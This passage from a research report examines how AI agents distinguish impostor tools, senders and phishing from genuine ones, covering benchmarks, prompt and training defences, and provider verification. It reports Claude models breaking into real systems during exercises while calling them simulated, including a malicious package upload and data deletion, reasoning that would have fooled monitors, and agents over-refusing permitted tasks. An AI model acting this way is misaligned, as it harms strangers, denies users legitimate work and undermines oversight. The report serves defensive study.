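Some of the harm falls on people other than the user. An impostor who obtains customer records also harms the customers. An agent that tells its user that an honest supplier is a fraudster may harm the supplier, so the agent's wording matters. Asking "Is this the address you normally use for them?" does less damage than an accusation if the supplier turns out to be genuine.

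### Malicious cases with honest twins

Three benchmarks from 2026 pair malicious cases with similar honest ones, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything. None tests impersonation alone, but they measure over-refusal of the kind a suspicious agent would show towards genuine parties.

Yan and colleagues built TRUST-BENCH, released in May, from 1,970 episodes. A tool behaves plausibly while the agent tries it out, then does harm only if the final call meets a hidden condition. For instance, one search tool does harm if the agent exports results with cross-checking switched off. In the matching harmless call, the agent keeps cross-checking on and exports nothing.

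*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, September 2026) used a simulated employee who pursued a forbidden goal over many turns, changing approach when the agent resisted. The employee might first ask for a summary of a confidential finance report, then ask the agent to send the report to an outsider, claiming that management had approved. False claims of authority appear in 8 of the 22 kinds of attack. In the "safe twin" of the finance example, the employee asks the agent to send the same report to an authorised colleague.

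*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, September 2026) separates how alarming a task sounds from whether the agent is allowed to do it. It uses four versions of each of 1,000 tasks. One alarming but permitted version asks the agent to "inject a fabricated invoice" into a budget log that stays in an isolated test environment. A harmless-sounding but forbidden version of the same task asks the agent to prepare an "adjusted" invoice ahead of an audit and upload it to the company's real financial system.

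The table gives percentages for selected systems. The AgentBoundary figures cover only disguised harmful tasks and permitted tasks that look alarming. That benchmark has no separate over-refusal rate.

| Test | System | Malicious cases stopped | Honest cases refused | Honest cases accepted or completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST-BENCH | VISTA-Guard, best version | 95.8 | 5.0 | 95.0 |
| TRUST-BENCH | GPT-5.4 as judge | 77.8 | 80.4 | 19.6 |
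| BLINDSPOT | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | 6 | 95 |
| BLINDSPOT | Claude Opus 4.6 | 96 | 16 | 74 |
| BLINDSPOT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 10 | 90 |
| BLINDSPOT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59 | 29 | 70 |
| BLINDSPOT | Mistral Large 3 | 42 | 32 | 62 |
| AgentBoundary | GPT-5.5 | 99.5 | – | 28.7 |
| AgentBoundary | Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9 | – | 40.4 |
| AgentBoundary | Kimi K3 | 99.5 | – | 58.7 |
| AgentBoundary | Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4 | – | 37.1 |
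| AgentBoundary | Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 66.4 | – | 90.2 |

Yan and colleagues trained a defence called VISTA-Guard to judge the final call from a structured summary of the tool's earlier behaviour and the call's inputs. The guard needed the earlier behaviour to tell harmless calls from malicious ones. A version built on Llama 3.1 8B blocked about 95 per cent of malicious calls with or without that history, but without it the guard also rejected 89 per cent of harmless calls, compared with 19 per cent when it had both kinds of evidence.

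The guard was stricter with tools it had not seen in training. In a separate test on such tools, it blocked 97.6 per cent of malicious calls, a higher rate than any version achieved on the main benchmark, but it also rejected 25.5 per cent of harmless ones.

Yan and colleagues score defences with max(0, 100 − 2M − 1.5R), where M is the percentage of malicious calls accepted and R is the percentage of harmless calls rejected. Refusing every call therefore scores zero, and so does accepting every call, as three existing safeguards did. The formula does not account for how rare malicious calls are. The best version of VISTA-Guard scored 84, but its error rates are almost the same as those of the agent in the earlier example, so if 1 call in 1,000 were malicious, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

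### Is over-refusal the price of safety?

The BLINDSPOT results suggest that stopping more attacks need not mean refusing more honest requests. Across the 13 models, those that let through more attacks also tended to refuse honest requests more often. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on both measures and Mistral Large 3 did worst. If the models differed mainly in caution, those that let through more attacks would refuse fewer honest requests, so they must differ mostly in how well they tell the two apart. Caution still explains some of the differences. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped more attacks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also refused honest requests more often.

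Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and at least one figure is wrong. They contrast Opus with Llama 3.3 70B, which they report completed 98 per cent of the safe twins and over-refused 9 per cent. Each case can have only one outcome, so these figures can't add up to 107 per cent.

AgentBoundary shows a much worse problem with honest tasks. GPT-5.5 blocked nearly every disguised harmful task but completed fewer than a third of the permitted ones that sounded alarming. Some of the uncompleted tasks may have been ordinary failures, but the uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90 per cent of the permitted tasks, against 37 per cent for the standard version, so even a fairly small model can do most of them. If every uncompleted permitted task counts as a false alarm, d′ is about 1.6 for the standard version and 1.7 for the uncensored one, while c rises from −1.1 to 0.4.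 Removing the model's refusals seems to have made it less cautious without much changing its ability to tell harmful tasks from permitted ones.

Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5's safety rate and completed twice as many of the permitted tasks, so GPT-5.5 was more cautious than necessary. The software around the model also mattered. When GPT-5.5 ran inside OpenClaw, it completed 37 per cent of the permitted tasks and was no less safe on the disguised ones.

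The permitted tasks were deliberately provocative, so these rates don't show how often agents refuse ordinary work. In one, the user wants to praise a student in a school bulletin but tells the agent to "penetrate" the bulletin system and "exploit" her achievements. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused this task but carried out its politely worded counterpart, which asked it to publish a bulletin about a student based on cultural stereotypes. It reacted to the wording of the requests rather than to what they asked for, so an impostor could avoid suspicion by wording a harmful request politely.

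Yang and colleagues trained a separate model to revise an agent's reasoning before each action. With this help, GPT-5.5 completed 58 per cent of the alarming but permitted tasks and still blocked 99.5 per cent of the disguised harmful ones. An untrained version of the revising model raised completion to 47 per cent but cut blocking to 88 per cent. The trained version also lowered GPT-5.5's safety rate over all four kinds of task, from 99.4 to 95.5 per cent.

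### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models, allows only Anthropic, the operator and the user to give Claude instructions. Claude should treat any instructions in tool results, documents or emails as information, not as commands. It also isn't required to follow instructions from other agents. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, similarly gave instructions in tool outputs no authority by default.

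An agent can refuse to take orders from a source and still believe what it reports. Under the constitution, Claude may trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return, and may treat an agent with suspicion once it is clear that the agent is adversarial or means harm.

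This resembles the human habit of believing by default, and it offers little protection against a good impostor. A fake version of a well-established tool benefits from trust in the real one, and an impostor agent that stays polite may never reveal its intentions.

Claude should assume by default that it is not talking to Anthropic, and be suspicious of unverified claims that it is. Anthropic rarely joins conversations, so many of these claims are probably false. Claude can be less wary when a message that claims to come from Anthropic or the operator asks it to be more cautious. It would follow that request from an ordinary user anyway, so a false claim would do little harm.

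Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The passage sets no threshold and doesn't discuss lookalike tools, so the model has to judge when asking is worthwhile. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

### Treating the real world as fake

Too much disbelief can also make an agent reckless. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

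In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security vendor's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic later showed the same tool outputs, one at a time and without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model. Those copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system.

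An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded it was on a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it eventually realised the mistake. This may have been luck, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran parts of the episode.

Claude Opus 4.7 instead made a mistake about identity, although nobody had impersonated anyone. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

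Suspicion usually makes an agent hold back, so if the suspicion is wrong, the user's legitimate task doesn't get done. But an agent that believes its whole environment is fake has less reason to hold back, and its mistakes can harm strangers. Gemini showed similar doubts in ScamWorld, where it often speculated that it was being tested.

It is less certain that disbelief caused the harm. The models had good reason to expect a simulation, since their instructions described one. In July, Anthropic largely accepted their stated belief as the explanation, but it now thinks their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue the task. When Anthropic edited the record to make the surroundings look more real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its disbelief may therefore have been partly an excuse.

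The rule for asking questions also applies here, where p is the chance that the surroundings are real, k is the loss from needlessly stopping an exercise and L is the harm to real systems. Even if p is only 1 per cent, the agent should stop whenever L is more than 99 times k. The harm from breaking into a company's database to win a training exercise is easily that large.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. Anthropic also found that some of its monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would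 have missed the original incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real.

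## Can models be made discerning without becoming paranoid?

Developers can try to make an agent harder to fool by adding advice to its instructions, having a second model check its actions, or retraining it. Any of these might make the agent more discerning or only more cautious. Some prominent tests don't show which, because they don't count the honest requests that the agent blocks.

### A page of security advice

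The password-manager company 1Password built a benchmark named SCAM (Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure), which gives a model simulated email, a browser and a password vault, then asks it to do ordinary office work. Every scenario contains a trap, such as a link to a fake login page or a contractor whose email domain is one character off. Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, reports that eight models ran 30 scenarios three times each and made 287 critical failures, meaning actions that would leak passwords, lose money or compromise a system. With 1,200 words of security advice in their instructions, the same models made 10. Their safety scores ranged from 35 to 92 per cent without the advice and from 95 to 99 per cent with it.

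(Meller's introduction mentions six models and a fall from 65 to 2. The published scores cover eight, and Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* also counts eight, so the larger figures seem to be the current ones.)

One rule in the advice, which applies directly to impersonation, tells the model to read a domain from right to left before visiting the page. In one scenario, an email linked to "acmecorp-sharepoint.com-docs.cloud", which belongs to whoever registered "com-docs.cloud". Without the advice, Claude Opus 4.6, the safest of the eight models, opened the link, took the user's real password from the vault and submitted it, and warned only afterwards that the domain was a lookalike. With the advice, it gave the warning while summarising the inbox and never opened the link. The model could evidently recognise the fake already,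 so the advice mainly made it check sooner.

A rule for reading addresses could well improve discernment, as a similar lesson did for people who played *Anti-Phishing Phil*. SCAM can't show whether it does, because every scenario contains a trap and legitimate work isn't scored. A model that refused every login and payment would presumably have done very well. 1Password also wrote both the advice and the scenarios. The advice mentions none of the scenarios, but its rule about reading documents before sharing them fits the one scenario that every model had failed. Meller calls the February 2026 results preliminary.

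The one-sentence warning in ScamWorld is better evidence, because Wu and colleagues also tested it on legitimate sites, where it reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly. The warning raised Qwen3.8 Flash's detection rate from 81 to 99 per cent.

### Telling a model to be careful

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) measured both kinds of error on a larger scale. Eleven models each decided whether to follow or block the links in 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, under ten different system prompts. A language model had written the emails, but the phishing links came from public lists of real attacks.

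Six of the prompts described a general attitude. The table gives the average rates over the eleven models, with d′ and c calculated from those averages.

| System prompt | Phishing blocked (%) | Genuine blocked (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security first | 93 | 57 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Balanced | 70 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Minimal instructions | 57 | 23 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Trusted context | 63 | 32 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
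| Helpful | 60 | 36 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Efficiency first | 45 | 26 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Compared with minimal instructions, a prompt that put security first made the models somewhat better at telling phishing from genuine emails (d′ rose by about 0.4), but mostly it made them more suspicious (c fell by about 1.1). They blocked more than half of the genuine emails. A prompt about avoiding delays made them worse at telling the two apart. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1 per cent of phishing emails under one of these prompts and 97 per cent under another.

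Adding a second warning does not necessarily help. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash blocked 53 per cent of phishing emails when all the wording was neutral and 98.5 per cent when the system prompt was about security. When the message presenting each email also stressed security, it blocked 86 per cent. Litvak does not give false alarm rates for this comparison, so it isn't clear whether the second warning made the model less suspicious or less discerning.

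### A rule that attackers can satisfy

Litvak then replaced general attitudes with a specific rule to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. This worked very well on the 2,000 test emails. With its best prompt, GPT-4o-mini blocked 94 per cent of phishing and 4 per cent of genuine emails, for a d′ of 3.3. When told to put security first, it had blocked over 99 per cent of phishing but also about 83 per cent of genuine emails, for a d′ of roughly 1.4.

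Litvak argues that narrow rules can damage models that are already good at detection, citing a fall in Claude Haiku 4.5's hit rate, but Haiku's false alarms fell much more. Across the six general prompts, it blocked 95 per cent of phishing emails and 81 per cent of genuine ones. With its best rule-based prompt, it blocked 91 per cent of phishing emails and 7 per cent of genuine ones. Its d′ rose from 0.7 to 2.8, so the rule made it far more discerning on these emails, although the first figure is a little too low because it pools prompts that produced different levels of caution.

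The rule suited these emails unusually well because the sender and the link had the same domain in 98.4 per cent of the genuine ones. In practice, attackers can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both the address and the link. Litvak's phishing emails included 73 with matching domains, and under the rule GPT-4o-mini blocked 30 per cent of them and Grok 4.1 Fast 19 per cent. Colleagues also often send links to Google Docs or Zoom, so Litvak wrote 100 extra genuine emails whose domains did not match. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 per cent of those and Grok 89 per cent.

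GPT-4o-mini's d′ is about −1.1 on these reversed cases and Grok's is about −2.1, which means both models blocked genuine emails more readily than phishing. Ordinary traffic would mix easy and reversed cases, so the overall d′ would lie somewhere between these values and 3.3, but an attacker can choose which kind of case the agent meets.

The models followed the rule. Litvak collected 281 explanations in which a model had let through a phishing email with matching domains. In 98 per cent, the reasoning was consistent with the rule, and 65 per cent explicitly cited the matching domains. Grok noted a strange path in one link, "/chase/poland/china.php", but dismissed it because the domains matched. On average, the models blocked 81 per cent of such emails with minimal instructions and 43 per cent with the rule.

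Litvak's tenth prompt kept the rule but let the model block an email with matching domains if something else looked wrong. The rule alone could not separate phishing emails from genuine ones here, because the phishing emails had matching domains, as did nearly all the genuine ones.

| Model and prompt | Matched-domain phishing blocked (%) | Genuine blocked (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, rule only | 30 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
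| GPT-4o-mini, rule with exception | 77 | 8 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule only | 63 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule with exception | 96 | 68 | 1.3 | −1.1 |

The same permission made GPT-4o-mini more discerning and Haiku less so. Haiku caught nearly all of the phishing, but it did this by blocking two thirds of everything else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 also reacted strongly, blocking 52 and 80 per cent of genuine emails. Advice that works on one model therefore needs a fresh test on the next, with honest emails included. (The models were mostly fast, cheap ones from early 2026 or before, since Litvak left out the slower reasoning models.)

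Litvak also argues that there is a limit to what prompts can fix. Ten of the matched-domain emails had got past GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok despite the exception, and when Litvak ran them again, between seven and nine got past each model. This is weak evidence, because Litvak had picked emails that had already got through and had set the models to answer as consistently as possible. The models' explanations are more informative. GPT-4o-mini described a domain that an attacker had registered as "established", although it had no record of the domain's age or owner. Rewording a prompt so that a model considers a domain's reputation doesn't give the model the information it needs to judge that reputation.

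### A second model that checks each action

A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and put a checker between its decisions and the browser. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, began by measuring how often five open-source web agents, all running on GPT-4o, fell for deceptive pages. They built 500 tasks in which a pop-up or an extra form field asked for something harmful, such as a bank card number or permission to use the camera. The attacks, which they called AgentBait, succeeded 67.5 per cent of the time on average.

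The researchers varied whether the pretext contradicted a fact the agent already had and whether the harmful action fitted or conflicted with the user's goal. Attacks succeeded most often, in 81 per cent of attempts, when the action fitted the goal and only the pretext was false, which is the case closest to pure impersonation. In their example of such a pretext, the agent knows that Bank of America uses "bankofamerica.com" and gets a request from "bankofanerica.com".

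Their checker, Supervisor, first extracts names, addresses and other facts from the user's instructions. It then sets limits based on which kinds of action the task requires and how sensitive the data may be. Before each risky action, a language model compares the page with those facts and the action with those limits. Software then carries out the action, or blocks it and issues a warning. For example, if the user has asked the agent to reply to "hr@company.com", the checker should stop a message to "hrs@company.com".

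| Defence | Reduction in successful attacks (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.7 |
| Supervisor | 78 | 79.0 |
| AGrail, an earlier action checker | 64 | 72.4 |

Supervisor stopped more attacks than AGrail and obstructed less ordinary work, so it must have been better at telling attacks from ordinary work. A safety prompt left ordinary work almost unchanged, at 81.4 per cent, but was the weakest of the five defences tested.

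The ordinary tasks, though, came from a general set of web tasks to which the researchers had added no pop-ups or extra fields, so they did not closely match the attacks. A checker that blocked every unexpected request for a card number would have done well on both measures, even if some real shops make such requests. Supervisor also needs a correct fact to compare with. Among 50 attacks that got past it, some succeeded because the user had said only "complete the form", so the checker treated the form's questions as acceptable. The agents' model is also old, and the ScamWorld warning suggests that newer models may need less help.

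### What training has to reward

Training changes the model itself. To make it more discerning, the training examples have to penalise unnecessary suspicion as well as gullibility.

Consider two emails that ask an agent for the same customer list. One comes from a colleague's usual address, and the other from a stranger who uses the colleague's name. The correct responses are to help in the first case and refuse in the second. In preference training, the developer shows the model a better and a worse response to each email and adjusts it towards the better one. Let m(x) be how far training has moved the model towards refusing email x, starting from zero. In a common method, direct preference optimisation, training tries to minimise a penalty, which for this pair is

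−ln σ(m(fake)) − ln σ(−m(genuine)),

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose the training data contain only the fake. The second term disappears, and the model can shrink the first towards zero by becoming more inclined to refuse everything. It never has to look at the address. With both emails, a general shift towards refusal lowers the first term but raises the second by more. If m is the same for both, the penalty is smallest at m = 0, where training began. The model can improve only by treating the two emails differently.

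Reinforcement learning has the same structure. The model writes a response, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Suppose a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1. If the examples are all fakes, the average score is 2H − 1, which a model can maximise by refusing every time. If half are genuine, the average score is

½(2H − 1) + ½(1 − 2F) = H − F.

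Always refusing now earns zero, and so does always helping. To earn more, the model has to find some difference between the fake and the genuine.

A model trained on pairs of genuine and fake emails will use any difference it finds between them, including one that the developer didn't intend. If the genuine emails are all short, or all have matching domains, the model can score well by learning that instead. The two emails in a pair therefore need to be alike in every respect except the one that reveals the fake.

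An exact copy of a tool has no such difference, so the score stays at zero however long training continues. The developer can still teach the model to ask. Suppose asking earns 0.5 whether the tool is real or fake. If p is the chance that the tool is fake, refusing earns 2p − 1 on average and helping earns 1 − 2p. Asking earns more than either when p is between 25 and 75 per cent, so the model learns to ask when it is unsure and otherwise to help or refuse.

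The size of the penalties also affects caution. *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) trained a checker to approve or reject an agent's clicks on web pages. The basic penalty for approving a deceptive click was ten times that for rejecting a legitimate one, before some smaller adjustments. If p is now the chance that a click is deceptive, the average reward is 1 − 11p for approving it and 2p − 1 for rejecting it. The checker should therefore reject a click once p exceeds 2/13, or about 15 per cent, whereas equal penalties would put the threshold at 50 per cent. The lower threshold can be sensible if deception does serious harm, but it makes the checker more cautious without making it any better at telling deceptive clicks from legitimate ones.

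The proportion of fakes in the training data matters for the same reason. A model trained on equal numbers of fake and genuine tools learns that any given tool has a 50% chance of being fake. In a company where 1 tool in 1,000 is an impostor, it will start out far too suspicious unless its instructions or surroundings correct this.

### Training without honest lookalikes

There is more evidence about such training from prompt injection than from impersonation, because developers have trained models against prompt injection for longer. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines StruQ and SecAlign, two well-known defences that retrain a model on both ordinary prompts and attacks. SecAlign uses preference training, with a good and a bad response to each attack. This differs from pairing an attack with an honest request that resembles it.

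In much of the training data, the injected command came late in the prompt. Li and colleagues therefore gave the models two harmless exam questions in a row. An undefended Llama 3 model refused 0.5 per cent of the first questions and 4 per cent of the second. With StruQ, it refused 6 per cent of the first and 90 per cent of the second. A Mistral model with SecAlign refused 1 per cent of the first and 90 per cent of the second. The defended models had apparently learned to treat whatever came second as an attack.

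The researchers also tested harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. Their headline figure, an increase in false refusals of up to 50 percentage points, comes from a separate filter, LakeraGuard, which flagged 9 per cent of ordinary safe prompts and 58.5 per cent of those with the words. The words explain only part of that increase, because LakeraGuard still flagged 48 per cent of the same prompts after Li and colleagues removed the words. Removing them had more effect on another filter, ProtectAI, whose rate fell from 54 to 24 per cent. The words had much less effect on the retrained models. Llama 3 refused 7 per cent of the prompts with the words when undefended, 12 per cent with StruQ and 16 per cent with SecAlign.

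Li and colleagues blame the lack of honest examples that resemble attacks. This is plausible, and the arithmetic of training supports it, but they did not test it by retraining a model with such examples.

### Training with both kinds of example

OpenAI has trained a model with such examples. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5 mini which instructions take priority. Under OpenAI's rules, system messages come first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool outputs. A typical training task had a high-priority instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote a lower-priority message to make GPT-5 mini break that instruction, tested it on GPT-5 mini as trained so far, and revised it a limited number of times. GPT-5 mini then gave several answers to the final message, and a short program scored them.

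In one family of tasks, by contrast, refusing counted as failure. The high-priority message might include a password and a note that it was not confidential, and the attacking model would reword a harmless request so that it looked forbidden. Guo and colleagues included these tasks because a model could otherwise learn a shortcut such as refusing whenever it sees a password.

On such tasks, the trained model's score rose from 0.79 to 1.00, as expected given that it had practised on similar ones. The result on Tensor Trust, a set of tasks from outside the training, is more useful. When a user's message conflicted with the developer's, the share of attacks the model resisted there rose from 76 to 91 per cent. Its score on the harmless versions fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. If every shortfall on the harmless versions was a false alarm, the model became more discerning, with d′ rising from about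 2.0 to 2.6, and also more cautious, with c falling from 0.3 to about 0.

The training also lowered other scores. The trained model won 66 per cent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model on everyday questions, down from 71, and a measure of how much users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The published results compare only the original model with the fully trained one, so they don't show how much the reversed tasks contributed.

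One of the attacks that Guo and colleagues kept out of training was a form of impersonation, a fake system message that gave the attacker authority. The trained model resisted it better than the original did. But real system messages reach the model through a separate channel, while the fake arrives inside the user's text. Software marks the difference, and an attacker who can only write text cannot copy that mark. Tool listings have no equivalent mark to show that they come from the genuine provider, so a model trained this way may have no way to apply what it learned to them.

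Zhang and colleagues' click checker seems to be the closest anyone has come to training against deceptive appearances on the web. Each deceptive page in their data had a correct button and a deceptive one, such as a fake download link, and they trained the checker on clicks on both. The training used reinforcement learning first, then another model analysed the checker's mistakes and wrote a short list of lessons to add to the checker's instructions.

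They tested each stage on 200 tasks with a small agent built on Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Checker | Tasks completed (%) | Deceptive clicks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 28 | 5.5 |
| Written lessons only | 15.5 | 4.5 |
| Both | 33.5 | 0 |

Each stage on its own seems to have made deception more common, but partly because the agent had previously clicked on almost nothing useful. Among attempts that ended at either button, the deceptive share fell from 24 per cent without a checker to 16 per cent with reinforcement learning and zero with both stages. The counts are small; 2 per cent is four tasks.

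Whether the agent became overcautious depended on the checker. UI-TARS, a stronger agent, completed 43.5 per cent of the tasks by itself and was deceived in 23.5 per cent of them. A small checker based on a 2-billion-parameter model eliminated the deceptive clicks, but it blocked too much and cut completion to 35.5 per cent. A larger checker reduced deceptive clicks to 1.5 per cent and raised completion to 58 per cent.

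Completion is an imperfect measure of false alarms here, because the checkers also rejected clicks on empty parts of the page and let the agent try again. For one agent, about 86 per cent of attempts were such misses before the checker was added. The main results also don't separate pages with a trap from pages without one.

### Does the lesson carry over?

Attackers change their methods, so what a model learns from one kind of impostor is much more useful if it also works on others. A lesson that works on new models may still fail against new attacks. Litvak wrote the rule about matching domains while testing Gemini models, and it worked unchanged on models from other companies. But when the attackers' domains matched, it failed on all of those models except Qwen 3, though Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek lost less than the rest.

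The results from IH-Challenge are more encouraging. Guo and colleagues had people attack the models and adapt their attacks as they went. The original GPT-5 mini resisted the attacks in 64 per cent of cases and the trained version in 88 per cent. Over 16 tests, including some unlike the training tasks, average robustness rose from 84 to 94 per cent. The gains were uneven, and the score stayed at 0.86 when a developer's message conflicted with the system message.

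Zhang and colleagues gave a commercial model the written lessons from their open models, without further training. Deceptive clicks fell from 25 to 19 per cent and completion rose from 54 to 62.5 per cent. The lessons transferred modestly to the new model, which was tested on the same four categories of deception as before.

The collapse in performance that Tan and colleagues found with adapted phishing emails is the best reason to test impersonation detection on new kinds of attack. A developer who had trained on the old emails and tested on similar ones would have seen a perfect score.

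### An experiment with lookalike tools

No published study appears to have trained a model to tell genuine tools from lookalikes and measured how often it accepts a fake and how often it rejects a real one, though the experiment would not be especially difficult.

Researchers would start with several hundred genuine tools and build an impostor of each. They would run every request twice, once with the genuine tool in the list and once with the impostor in its place. The wording of the request, the other tools and the order of the list would stay the same. The client would label each tool with the address its listing came from, and the agent could look up the provider's official address, so it would always have a way to detect the impostor.

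Two further sets would act as controls. In the first, two honest companies would offer tools with similar names and descriptions, and the agent should use the one the user asked for. In the second, the researchers would remove the labels and the official address, so that the impostor was an exact copy. A d′ above zero on the second set would mean that the test contained an unintended clue to the answer. When an exact copy appears beside its original, the agent should ask the user before choosing.

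The researchers would then compare five versions of the same model:

- the original;
- the original with a page of security advice;
- a version trained only on impostors;
- a version trained on matched pairs;
- a version trained on ordinary tool tasks, to account for the effect of extra practice.

The three trained versions would get the same number of examples. If the argument about rewards is right, training on impostors alone should raise hits and false alarms together and leave d′ roughly unchanged, while training on matched pairs should raise d′.

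Some impostors would have misspelt names or lookalike letters from another alphabet, while others would be full copies at the wrong address or copies that claim official approval. Researchers would train each version of the model on some of these kinds and hold the others back for the final test, varying which kinds they held back. If d′ rose only on the familiar kinds, the model would have learned to spot particular tricks. If it also rose on the unfamiliar kinds, the model would probably have learned to compare a tool's claimed identity with where it came from.

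With 400 impostors and 400 genuine tools of each kind, a d′ of about 2.6 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.24. That is precise enough to detect an improvement like GPT-5 mini's on Tensor Trust, but only barely if the two versions are compared on separate samples.

A test with equal numbers of genuine and fake tools can't show how an agent behaves when fakes are rare. The researchers could instead run 500 sessions of 200 tool choices each and hide one impostor in each of 100 sessions, so that the agent meets an average of one impostor per 1,000 choices. With 100 impostors, they could estimate the agent's hit rate to within about 6 percentage points if it was near 90 per cent. The 99,900 genuine choices would be enough to distinguish a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent, even if errors within a session tended to occur together.

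The researchers would score wrong calls, refusals and questions separately, and would ask each version directly whether the tool was genuine. A version that identified the impostor but called it anyway would need different training from one that failed to recognise it. An attacking model would also rewrite the impostors' listings against each trained version, as Guo and colleagues' attacker did during training. A fixed set of fakes would not show what an attacker could do after studying the agent.

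## When should an agent check identity instead of judging appearance?

An agent needs evidence from outside the listing to tell a perfect copy of a tool from the original. The client can verify who runs each tool or test how each tool behaves.

### Tying a tool to its provider

Anbiaee and colleagues, whose full copies fooled three models every time, argue that caution alone is not enough, because a cautious model asks more questions but still can't tell the providers apart. They call for provider-bound identity, in which the client verifies who supplies a tool before running it in that provider's name. Permission checks only limit what a tool may do once the agent has picked it. Anbiaee and colleagues suggest signed listings, stable identifiers, schema fingerprints and client-side enforcement, but test none of these.

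The provider signs a listing with a secret private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. Changing even one letter makes the signature invalid, but an impostor can still copy the whole listing along with its valid signature. The signed text therefore has to include the address where the tool runs, and the client has to refuse a copy that comes from any other address.

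A stable identifier is a name that only one provider can hold, such as "com.example/weather". With it, the client can record exactly which tool the user chose, which it couldn't do with "get_weather" because any provider could use that name. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a text, and almost any change to the text changes the code. If the client stores the schema's fingerprint when the user approves a tool, it can ask for approval again when the schema changes.

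The client should enforce all this before the model chooses. If the user has already picked a provider, the client can remove other providers' tools of the same name from the list, so the model cannot pick the wrong one. Showing the model a "verified" label is a weaker protection because an impostor's description can also claim verification. In the misbinding experiment, such claims made even the most cautious model choose worse.

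*Cartograph* (Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with some of these parts. The operator's language model writes a new description of every tool. The operator signs each description together with the server's address and a fingerprint of the schema, and software checks the signature before the agent sees the tool. Praise in the provider's text has less effect because the software ranks tools by the operator's text and uses the provider's at most as a hint. On a system with 374 tools, the software included the right tool in its five suggestions for 82 per cent of 49 test requests and hid it from the agent in the rest. None of the evaluations involved an impostor. The signature shows that the operator approved a description, but the operator still has to connect to the right server.

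### What the protocol and its registry verify

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification lists seven fields for a tool, none of which holds a signature or a verified provider. A server may change its list of tools, and should notify clients that have subscribed to changes. The specification also recommends that a human be able to deny any call, but this helps only if the human can tell whose tool is about to run.

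The official registry, a catalogue of public servers, does check identity. According to its Model Context Protocol documentation, which still described it as a preview in late November 2026, publishers must log in through GitHub or prove that they control a web domain. They can do the latter by placing a public key in the domain's records or in a file on its website. The proof determines how the server's name begins. A GitHub user named alice can publish "io.github.alice/weather-server", and only someone who controls example.com can publish names that begin with "com.example". Only an organisation's owners can now publish under its GitHub name, so ordinary members can no longer overwrite its servers.

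The registry establishes who controls a name, but not whether the name belongs to the company the user has in mind. Whoever registers "example-login.com" can publish under "com.example-login". The registry still helps, because an impersonator has to use a similar name instead of an identical one, which gives the agent some way to detect the copy.

The agent also has to see the verified name when it chooses. The client gets its tool listings from the running server, which reports an unverified name, so the client itself has to add the registry's name to the listings. Users can connect to servers that are not in the registry. Agyemang and colleagues point out that the registry leaves further curation and security checks of registered servers to the services that build on it.

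### Recognising a tool by its answers

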